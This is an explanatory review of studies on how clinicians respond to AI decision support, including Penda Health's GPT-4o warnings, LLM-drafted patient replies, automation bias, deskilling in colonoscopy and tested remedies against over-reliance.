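The marking schemes probably exaggerate the gap as well. Goh and colleagues and Everett and colleagues both used a 19-point scheme that gave only 4 points for the final diagnosis and next steps. The other 15 were for naming plausible diagnoses and listing the evidence for and against each. A doctor who has recognised the disease may not bother to write out evidence that a language model can readily list. In the trial on treatment decisions, longer answers scored higher, and adjusting for length cut GPT-4's benefit from 6.5 points to 3.7.

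Wu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their scoring, which often counted advice as missing if a doctor had only implied it. Many of the omissions were counselling and follow-up advice, such as "come back if it gets worse", which a doctor might not write down but would probably say to a patient. But scoring cannot explain everything. Bentegeac and colleagues counted only whether the correct diagnosis was among the top three, and doctors who had seen GPT-5's suggestions still scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5.

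## Will clinicians come to ignore chatbots as they ignored alerts?

Doctors in the trials on written cases often left good advice out of their answers, even though they had no other patients to attend to. On a busy day they might not ask for advice at all. But a chatbot that shows nothing until somebody asks a question cannot cause alert fatigue in the original sense. Doctors who lose interest stop opening it, but at Saint-Luc in Brussels the number of conversations per day was still rising after five months.

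Clinicians can develop fatigue when software shows them text from a language model that they didn't ask for. Some record systems already draft replies to patients, summarise charts and prepare orders. The most detailed evidence on unrequested warnings comes from Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, because it tried the same kind of advice first on request and then automatically.

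### From a button to a background check

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and work without a doctor in the room. In February 2024 Penda added an "AI Consult" button to its electronic record. Clinicians who clicked it received comments on the visit from OpenAI's GPT-4o. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that use of the button rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. It also warns that overconfident clinicians may not ask for advice, a weakness that MYCIN's design shared.

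Clinicians who asked for advice often did not follow it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which the clinician had clicked the button for advice. In 62% of these visits, the clinician did not change the notes afterwards. The first version of the notes contained a safety risk in 547 visits, and the clinician removed or reduced the risk after seeing the advice in only 118 of them (22%).

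Clinicians seemed more likely to follow bad advice than good advice, but the percentages exaggerate the difference. The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and clinicians at least partly adopted them in 67 (58%). When Agweyu and colleagues audited the cases flagged as most serious, they found that many were matters of judgement and most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can follow that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas good advice usually requires a change.

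In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a check that runs by itself:

1. The clinician finishes one part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs, and moves to the next.
2. The software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, with a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of minor and serious problems.
3. Within about three seconds, the model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
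4. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
5. The clinician changes the plan or leaves it alone. After a change, the model checks again.

Penda ran into many of the problems hospitals have with drug alerts. Early versions raised too many red warnings about missing details in the patient's history, so the team rewrote the model's instructions to be more lenient. In testing, acknowledging one red warning could trigger another check and another warning. The team also tried checking only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

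### The first Penda study

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly chosen about half the clinicians at each clinic to receive the warnings. For the others, the model ran but its warnings were hidden, so the researchers could count how many those clinicians would have seen. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

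The main comparison covers the last seven weeks. The error rates below follow from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Approximate rate without warnings | Approximate rate with warnings | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% |

In the first month, diagnostic and treatment errors fell by only 6.4% and 4.3%, and either reduction could have been due to chance. Clinicians were largely ignoring the warnings. Penda found that at the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, both in the group that saw the warnings and in the group that didn't.

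Penda then began coaching. Colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, managers discussed real cases in which a red warning had improved care, and each clinician learned how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. Unresolved warnings fell to about 20% of visits among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid mistakes before any warning appeared. The share of their visits that started with a red warning fell from 45% to 35%.

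Even after the coaching, clinicians left many warnings unresolved. If every visit that ended in red had also started in red, they resolved the problem in about 15 of every 35 visits that started in red, or 43%. The estimate is rough because a later change to the plan can cause a new warning.

The coaching was probably not the only cause of the improvement. During the first month Penda also fixed a fault that had delayed the warnings, and red warnings had not been reliably visible. Some clinicians who seemed to ignore warnings may have received them too late or never seen them.

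Better notes may also explain part of the fall in errors. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and the reviewers judged care only from the notes. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but started recording the answer only when using the tool would appear to have improved. The reviewers agreed only modestly with one another about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI, whose model Penda used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

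The warnings took time. Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer.

### The follow-up trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a larger test of the background check's effect on patients' health, which began four days after the first study ended. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the check. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had it and 2.0% of the rest. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from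 a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the check, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It could also have missed rare but important successes, which hardly affect an average over 9,000 patients. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer named Njeri, who credits the tool with leading her to find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the tool in the earlier study, and any lessons they remembered would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

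This trial added no new incentives to use the tool, so it is a better guide to how clinicians respond without a coaching campaign. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

How attentive the clinicians look depends on whether partial compliance counts as acceptance. If it does, they overrode 23% of the warnings, far fewer than the nine in ten typical of drug alerts. If it doesn't, they overrode about 80%. The panel took the stricter view and judged 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified, which must include at least 289 of the 573 partial responses.

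Penda's warnings, unlike most drug alerts, were mostly sound, yet clinicians did not use much of the advice. Better warnings evidently do not guarantee that clinicians will act on them. Fatigue does not explain all of the unused advice, because a clinician may lack a recommended drug, disagree with the advice or have already sent the patient away.

The warnings may also have been sound partly because errors were common. In the first study, about half of visits had a treatment error, so even a mediocre check would often have been right. A hospital that used Penda's design on a ward with few serious mistakes could have the problem of false alerts again.

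### Drafted replies that clinicians seldom send

US patients can write to their doctors through online portals, and several health systems have used GPT-4 to draft replies in the doctors' inboxes. The clinician can edit the draft or start with a blank reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, many of them simulations. Of those that used real inboxes, the four most useful here are by English, Afshar, Garcia and Tai-Seale, each with colleagues.

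| Study | Amount of text | Share of drafts that clinicians used | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues | 21,323 drafts | 12% | Not timed |
| Afshar and colleagues | 7,605 drafts, then 2,573 | 17.5%, then 35.8% | Not timed |
| Garcia and colleagues | 9,621 drafts | 20% | No change in reading or writing time |
| Tai-Seale and colleagues | 10,679 replies | Not measured | More time reading, no change in replying |

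Clinicians therefore left about four in five drafts unused in most of these pilots, and the drafts counted as "used" include ones they edited. In the Afshar study, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also describes editing as nearly universal.

A change in users could account for much of the doubling of draft use in the Afshar study. The first figure is for 27 physicians, while the later group of 44 included 17 nurses, and English and colleagues found that nurses were more likely than doctors to recommend the tool. Garcia and colleagues' figure covers only five weeks, according to *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout*. Neither result shows whether the same clinician uses more or fewer drafts after a year.

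Some drafts were of little use because the model had too little information about the patient. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, the model had access to a patient's drugs but not notes from earlier visits. Reviewers found that 40% of drafts on general matters and 53% of those on clerical matters had weaknesses in how they delivered information. Improving the model's instructions may not be enough. When Afshar and colleagues did so, clinicians gave fewer drafts a "thumbs down" but did not use more of them.

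A useful draft also has to save a lot of time to make up for the time spent reading the others. If a clinician spends 15 seconds reading each draft and uses one in five, the useful one must save more than 75 seconds for the drafts to save time overall. Clinicians who stop reading the drafts save the reading time but lose the benefit of the useful ones, much like doctors who close every alert unread.

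Drafts may help clinicians even when they don't save time. In Garcia and colleagues' pilot, clinicians spent as long on their messages as before, but their average score for how demanding they found the work fell from 61 to 47. Perhaps editing a draft is less tiring than writing a reply from scratch. The pilot compared the same service before and after the change, so enthusiasm for a new tool may explain some of the improvement.

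### Is checking fluent text a new form of fatigue?

A drug alert is usually a few lines long, and a clinician who has seen it before can recognise it at a glance. A chatbot's draft or summary is different each time. To check it properly, the clinician has to compare its statements with the record and notice what it leaves out. A sentence with a wrong dose can be as well written as the correct ones around it, so the quality of the prose doesn't help the clinician find the error.

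Several studies have measured parts of this burden. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and sent longer replies. Hu and colleagues include a simulation in which the AI's replies were about three times as long as clinicians' own. In another simulation, GPT-4 answered 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of its drafts would have posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. At that rate, a clinician would check about 14 drafts for each dangerous one. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but that also makes each check less likely to find one.

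None of these results shows fatigue. The equivalent of alert fatigue would be clinicians checking drafts less carefully over time. Researchers could measure this by planting errors in drafts and seeing whether the same clinicians catch fewer after six months than in the first week. Longer reading times show that checking takes effort, and they might even be a good sign, since clinicians who had given up checking would presumably read faster.

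The evidence from Penda is also mostly against fatigue. Clinicians' responses to red warnings improved over 11 weeks, although the software checked each visit seven or eight times on average. Among the tenth of clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved, however, responses began to worsen again towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had disengaged. Eleven weeks is also short compared with the 36 weeks over which doctors' responses to clinical-trial alerts declined in the example that Ancker and colleagues cite.

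All 36 clinicians who answered Penda's survey said the tool improved their care, but some complained of alert fatigue, and one said the tool kept changing its approach to managing the patient. Only 63% of the clinicians with the tool responded, and those who were frustrated with it may have been less likely to reply.

The claim that checking AI text tires clinicians as alerts did is therefore plausible but unproven. The comparison can also mislead, because a tired doctor who closes an alert unread rejects the computer's advice, whereas sending an AI draft unread means accepting it.

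### Could language models reduce the old alerts?

Language models might also help hospitals fix their existing alerts. Janumpally, Nanua and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education*, argue that rule-based alerts are often unspecific and badly timed, whereas a language model can take the patient's circumstances into account and respond to clinicians. This is an opinion about what the technology could do, not a measurement, but it is reasonable because many false alerts arise when the software cannot use facts already in the notes.

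Hospitals could improve alerts by learning from the clinicians who override them. Many systems let clinicians type a comment when they override an alert, and a complaint that the patient has already had the test can reveal a fault in the rule. Hospitals seldom read these comments because there are so many. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) examined a year of comments from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. GPT-4 and two physicians separately summarised the comments on eight alerts, and five specialists in decision support rated the summaries. GPT-4 wrote five of the eight highest-rated summaries, and the specialists found its summaries more complete and more useful than the physicians'.

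That result is encouraging because it addresses a shortage of staff time. But Liu and colleagues tested only the summaries. Someone would still have to change the rules, and the study did not measure whether clinicians then overrode fewer alerts.

A language model could also write the rules. In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for rules to sort COVID-19 patients by urgency, then applied the rules to 3,277 past assessments. Even when the researchers told the models which measurements to use, the best set of rules agreed with the clinicians' rules only about 82% of the time, and the worst about 32%. The researchers suggest using such rules as a first draft for clinicians to correct. They did not test the rules in live patient care, and several of the models are now well out of date.

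The most ambitious idea is to have a model read the patient's record and suppress alerts that do not apply. In the earlier example, a check raises 108 alerts, of which nine are real. A filter that removed 80% of the false alerts and one of the real ones would leave about 20 false and 8 real, raising the share of correct alerts from 8% to 29%. Clinicians would have far fewer false alerts to dismiss, but the hospital would be responsible for the real alert that the filter removed.

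Neither Liu and colleagues nor Sivasothy and colleagues measured overrides in live use, so their results do not show that language models have made clinicians heed more alerts. Penda halved its unresolved warnings in live use, but those were new warnings that a language model had written, and the improvement came after weeks of coaching and repairs. A hospital could try the same coaching with its existing drug alerts, but persuading doctors to heed them would be a mistake unless the hospital first removed most of the false ones.

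## Could clinicians trust chatbots too much instead?

Over-reliance is the reverse of alert fatigue, because the clinician accepts wrong advice instead of dismissing a correct warning. A doctor who does whatever usually works will make both mistakes. In the invented example of 1,000 drug orders, 99 of the 108 alerts were false, so a doctor who closed every alert unread would be right 92% of the time. If a chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly, a doctor who accepts every answer unread is right 95% of the time.

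*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A doctor can look up one potassium result in seconds but might need 20 minutes to check a summary of a month's notes.

### Wrong advice before chatbots

Researchers had measured over-reliance long before ChatGPT. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for them. The software gave no alerts for three patients and correctly warned about the dangerous drug for another three. For the remaining three, it missed the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and gave them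 a drug reference to check.

| Alerts | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students obeyed most of the false warnings. They also treated the lack of a warning as a sign that a drug was safe, since they missed far more dangerous drugs when the software failed to warn them than when they knew it was not checking. Yet the same students also made the opposite error, overriding the correct alert in 8.3% of scenarios.

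Hospital clinicians behave very differently from the students in the experiment, often overriding nine alerts in ten. This may be because only seven of the students had any training in electronic prescribing, so few could have spent years closing false alerts. Also, about half the alerts in the experiment were correct, a much larger share than in many hospitals.

Practising doctors also change correct prescriptions after wrong advice. Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, gave 26 British general practitioners 20 prescribing cases each. The doctors answered each case, saw advice that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their answer. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2% of all cases, while the advice improved their decision in 13.1%. The 5.2% looks small partly because the advice was wrong in only 156 of the 520 cases. If the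 doctors' first answers were right in about half of those 156, they gave up roughly a third of those right answers.

Wrong advice can affect treatment without changing how a doctor reads a test. *The Effect of Erroneous Computer Interpretation of ECGs on Resident Decision Making* (2009) describes a trial in which 105 junior doctors in the United States read the same electrocardiogram. Some copies included a computer reading that wrongly reported a shortage of blood to the heart. Of the doctors who saw that reading, 30% recommended a procedure to restore the blood supply, compared with 10% of the others. But the trial detected no effect on the doctors' own interpretation of the electrocardiogram. It used only one electrocardiogram, so the effect might be larger or smaller with others.

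In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues tested 30 junior doctors on 100 tracings. When the researchers attached a wrong diagnosis to a tracing, doctors training in cardiology agreed with it 30.7% of the time and doctors from other specialties 42.3%.

Experience also seems to help clinicians resist wrong suggestions about images, but not enough to prevent many errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from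 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists were rating how suspicious each X-ray looked, so a wrong rating did not necessarily mean a missed cancer.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a separate eye-tracking study in which radiologists typically detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% of those the AI had missed. They also spent less time looking at those cancers.

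These were all experiments, but software has misled doctors in ordinary practice too. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 patients in Swedish primary care for whom electrocardiogram software had reported one of two heart-rhythm disorders. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors failed to correct 36 of these errors, and 12 patients received blood-thinning treatment they did not need.

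### Trials with flawed chatbot advice

Researchers can test for over-reliance on chatbots by deliberately putting errors into the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this kind, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Each of 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, based on GPT-4o, as well as their usual resources. Half the physicians received sound recommendations for every case, while the other half received recommendations with clinically significant errors in three of the six.

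Physicians offered only sound advice averaged 84.9%, while those offered some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (plausible range 8.3 to 19.7). If the second group's scores were unaffected on the three cases with sound advice, they were about 28 points lower on the three with flawed advice. The second group's first-choice diagnoses were right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the first group. Using ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that only about 70% of physicians did, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice.

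This happened even though all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the damage. It also compared flawed advice with perfect advice rather than with no advice, so the physicians may still have done better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than without one.

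*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* tested physicians with errors that a system called CORA produced itself, which is more realistic than planting errors. The 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, and could then change their own answers. CORA used Llama 4 Scout, a much weaker model than today's best.

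The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 110 of 171 cases and rejected the correct advice in the other 36%. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases and followed the wrong advice in the other 35%. Simply telling these physicians to trust the system less would probably lead them to follow less wrong advice but also to reject more correct advice.

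### How many wrong answers get through?

Suppose clinicians ask a tool 1,000 questions and it answers 95% correctly. That leaves 50 wrong answers. If the clinicians catch half of them, they accept the other 25. In general, the number of wrong answers accepted is

questions × (1 − accuracy) × (1 − catch rate).

The catch rate matters as much as the accuracy.

| Tool's accuracy | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Accepted if clinicians catch 80% | Accepted if they catch 50% | Accepted if they catch 10% |
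|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| 95% | 50 | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| 97% | 30 | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| 99% | 10 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

If a tool's accuracy improves from 95% to 97% and clinicians still catch half of its errors, the number of errors they accept in 1,000 cases falls from 25 to 15. But if they trust the better tool so much that they catch only 10% of its errors, the number rises to 27. A large enough improvement rules this out, because at 99% accuracy clinicians would accept only 10 errors even if they caught none.

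There are two reasons to expect the catch rate to fall as errors become rarer. First, each check is less likely to find an error. A clinician who checks every answer finds an average of one error per 20 answers at 95% accuracy, but only one per 100 at 99%. At two minutes per check, finding an error takes 40 minutes with the first tool and more than three hours with the second. Second, developers may remove the obvious mistakes first and leave the plausible ones. The researchers who tested CORA warn that a system can become more accurate on average while its remaining errors become harder to catch.

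This is still a hypothesis about chatbots. In the Pakistani trial, the group that was shown errors saw them in half its cases, far more than a hospital should tolerate, and the trial did not test other error rates. The Swedish software was wrong about only 9% of the rhythm disorders it reported, and doctors corrected at most 60% of those errors. Novotny's junior doctors rejected wrong diagnoses at a similar rate when half the suggestions were wrong, but the two studies differ too much to show whether the error rate affects the share of errors doctors catch. A hospital would have to measure how often its own clinicians catch errors, especially since leading models differ widely in how often they guess.

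### Do clinicians lose skill?

The catch rate would also fall if clinicians who relied on AI became worse at the task themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI used there marks possible growths on the video and is not a chatbot.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI for colonoscopy on some days but not others in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after,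 a drop of 6.0 percentage points with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

Loss of skill is only one possible explanation. The study was not randomised, and its authors list several other changes and gaps:

- The centres performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list.
- The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not tell whether the doctors had hurried.
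- Detection fell most at the centres with the highest initial rates, which may have been unusually high by chance.

Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the system arrived. The AI may have made up for only part of a loss of skill, but a change in patients or workload could also have lowered the rates both with and without it. Three months also seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose much ability, although they could have become less attentive.

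In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish over-reliance from "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise a task less because a tool does it reliably and turn their attention elsewhere. They consider reallocation unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with the AI off. In reply, the Polish researchers called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

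A later Norwegian study found no such effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. The result is less certain for the inexperienced group because some of its doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last period.

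*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years and found no decline in their detection rate without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that the researchers included developers of the system. A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths, which would be a harm during use rather than a loss of skill.

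The evidence for lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy is therefore mixed, and none of it measures whether doctors who use chatbots become worse at diagnosis. A chatbot could affect more of a doctor's reasoning than a marker on a video does. But doctors choose when to consult one, and might still reason through most cases unaided.

### Testing the remedies

One proposed remedy is to make clinicians answer before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security audits, cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Even so, Goddard's general practitioners and the physicians who used CORA all answered first, and some still gave up correct answers. Answering first can also make clinicians stick to their own mistakes, as the results from radiologists and from Everett and colleagues suggest.

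Another remedy is to show clinicians how reliable each answer is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and its advice contained deliberate errors in three. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each answer, both based on the average of three other language models' ratings. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the comparison group, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

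This is the most direct evidence that a warning can help, but the researchers had inserted the errors, and other models may detect those more easily than mistakes they and ChatGPT both make. The benefit could also shrink when errors are rarer. Suppose a traffic light turns red for 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, 50 of the 500 red lights are false alarms. If only 5% are wrong, 95 of the 140 red lights are false alarms. Clinicians might then ignore red lights as they ignore drug alerts.

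Linked sources let clinicians check an answer, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The physicians who used CORA judged whether each cited passage supported its answer:

| Physician's judgement | Adopted CORA's correct answer after being wrong | Kept their own correct answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passage supported CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
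| No passage supported CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians thought a cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without proving the point, and the researchers suggest that tools should tell users when this is the case. However, the physician was initially right and CORA wrong in only 48 decisions. Physicians also judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have been more likely to see support for it. The study had no group without citations, so it does not show that removing them would help.

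Explanations can also lead clinicians to trust a chatbot too much. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained significant errors. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A link to the exact laboratory result should therefore help more than a link to a 60-page guideline.

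Suggesting several diagnoses may be safer than suggesting one. The junior doctors in Novotny's study were most accurate when each tracing came with four possible diagnoses. But the correct diagnosis was always among the four, which no real program can guarantee, and the doctors had already seen every tracing twice.

Planted errors have less support as a remedy, because researchers have mostly used them to measure over-reliance rather than to reduce it. In principle, they could keep clinicians alert by making errors more common. If a tool that is 99% accurate gives 1,000 answers and the hospital adds 40 wrong ones, a clinician who checks everything will find an error about once in 21 answers instead of once in 100. The hospital would also learn what share of the planted errors clinicians catch. But clinicians would have 40 more answers to check, and the hospital would have to withdraw every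 planted error they missed before it affected a patient. This is simple in a training exercise but much riskier in a live patient record.
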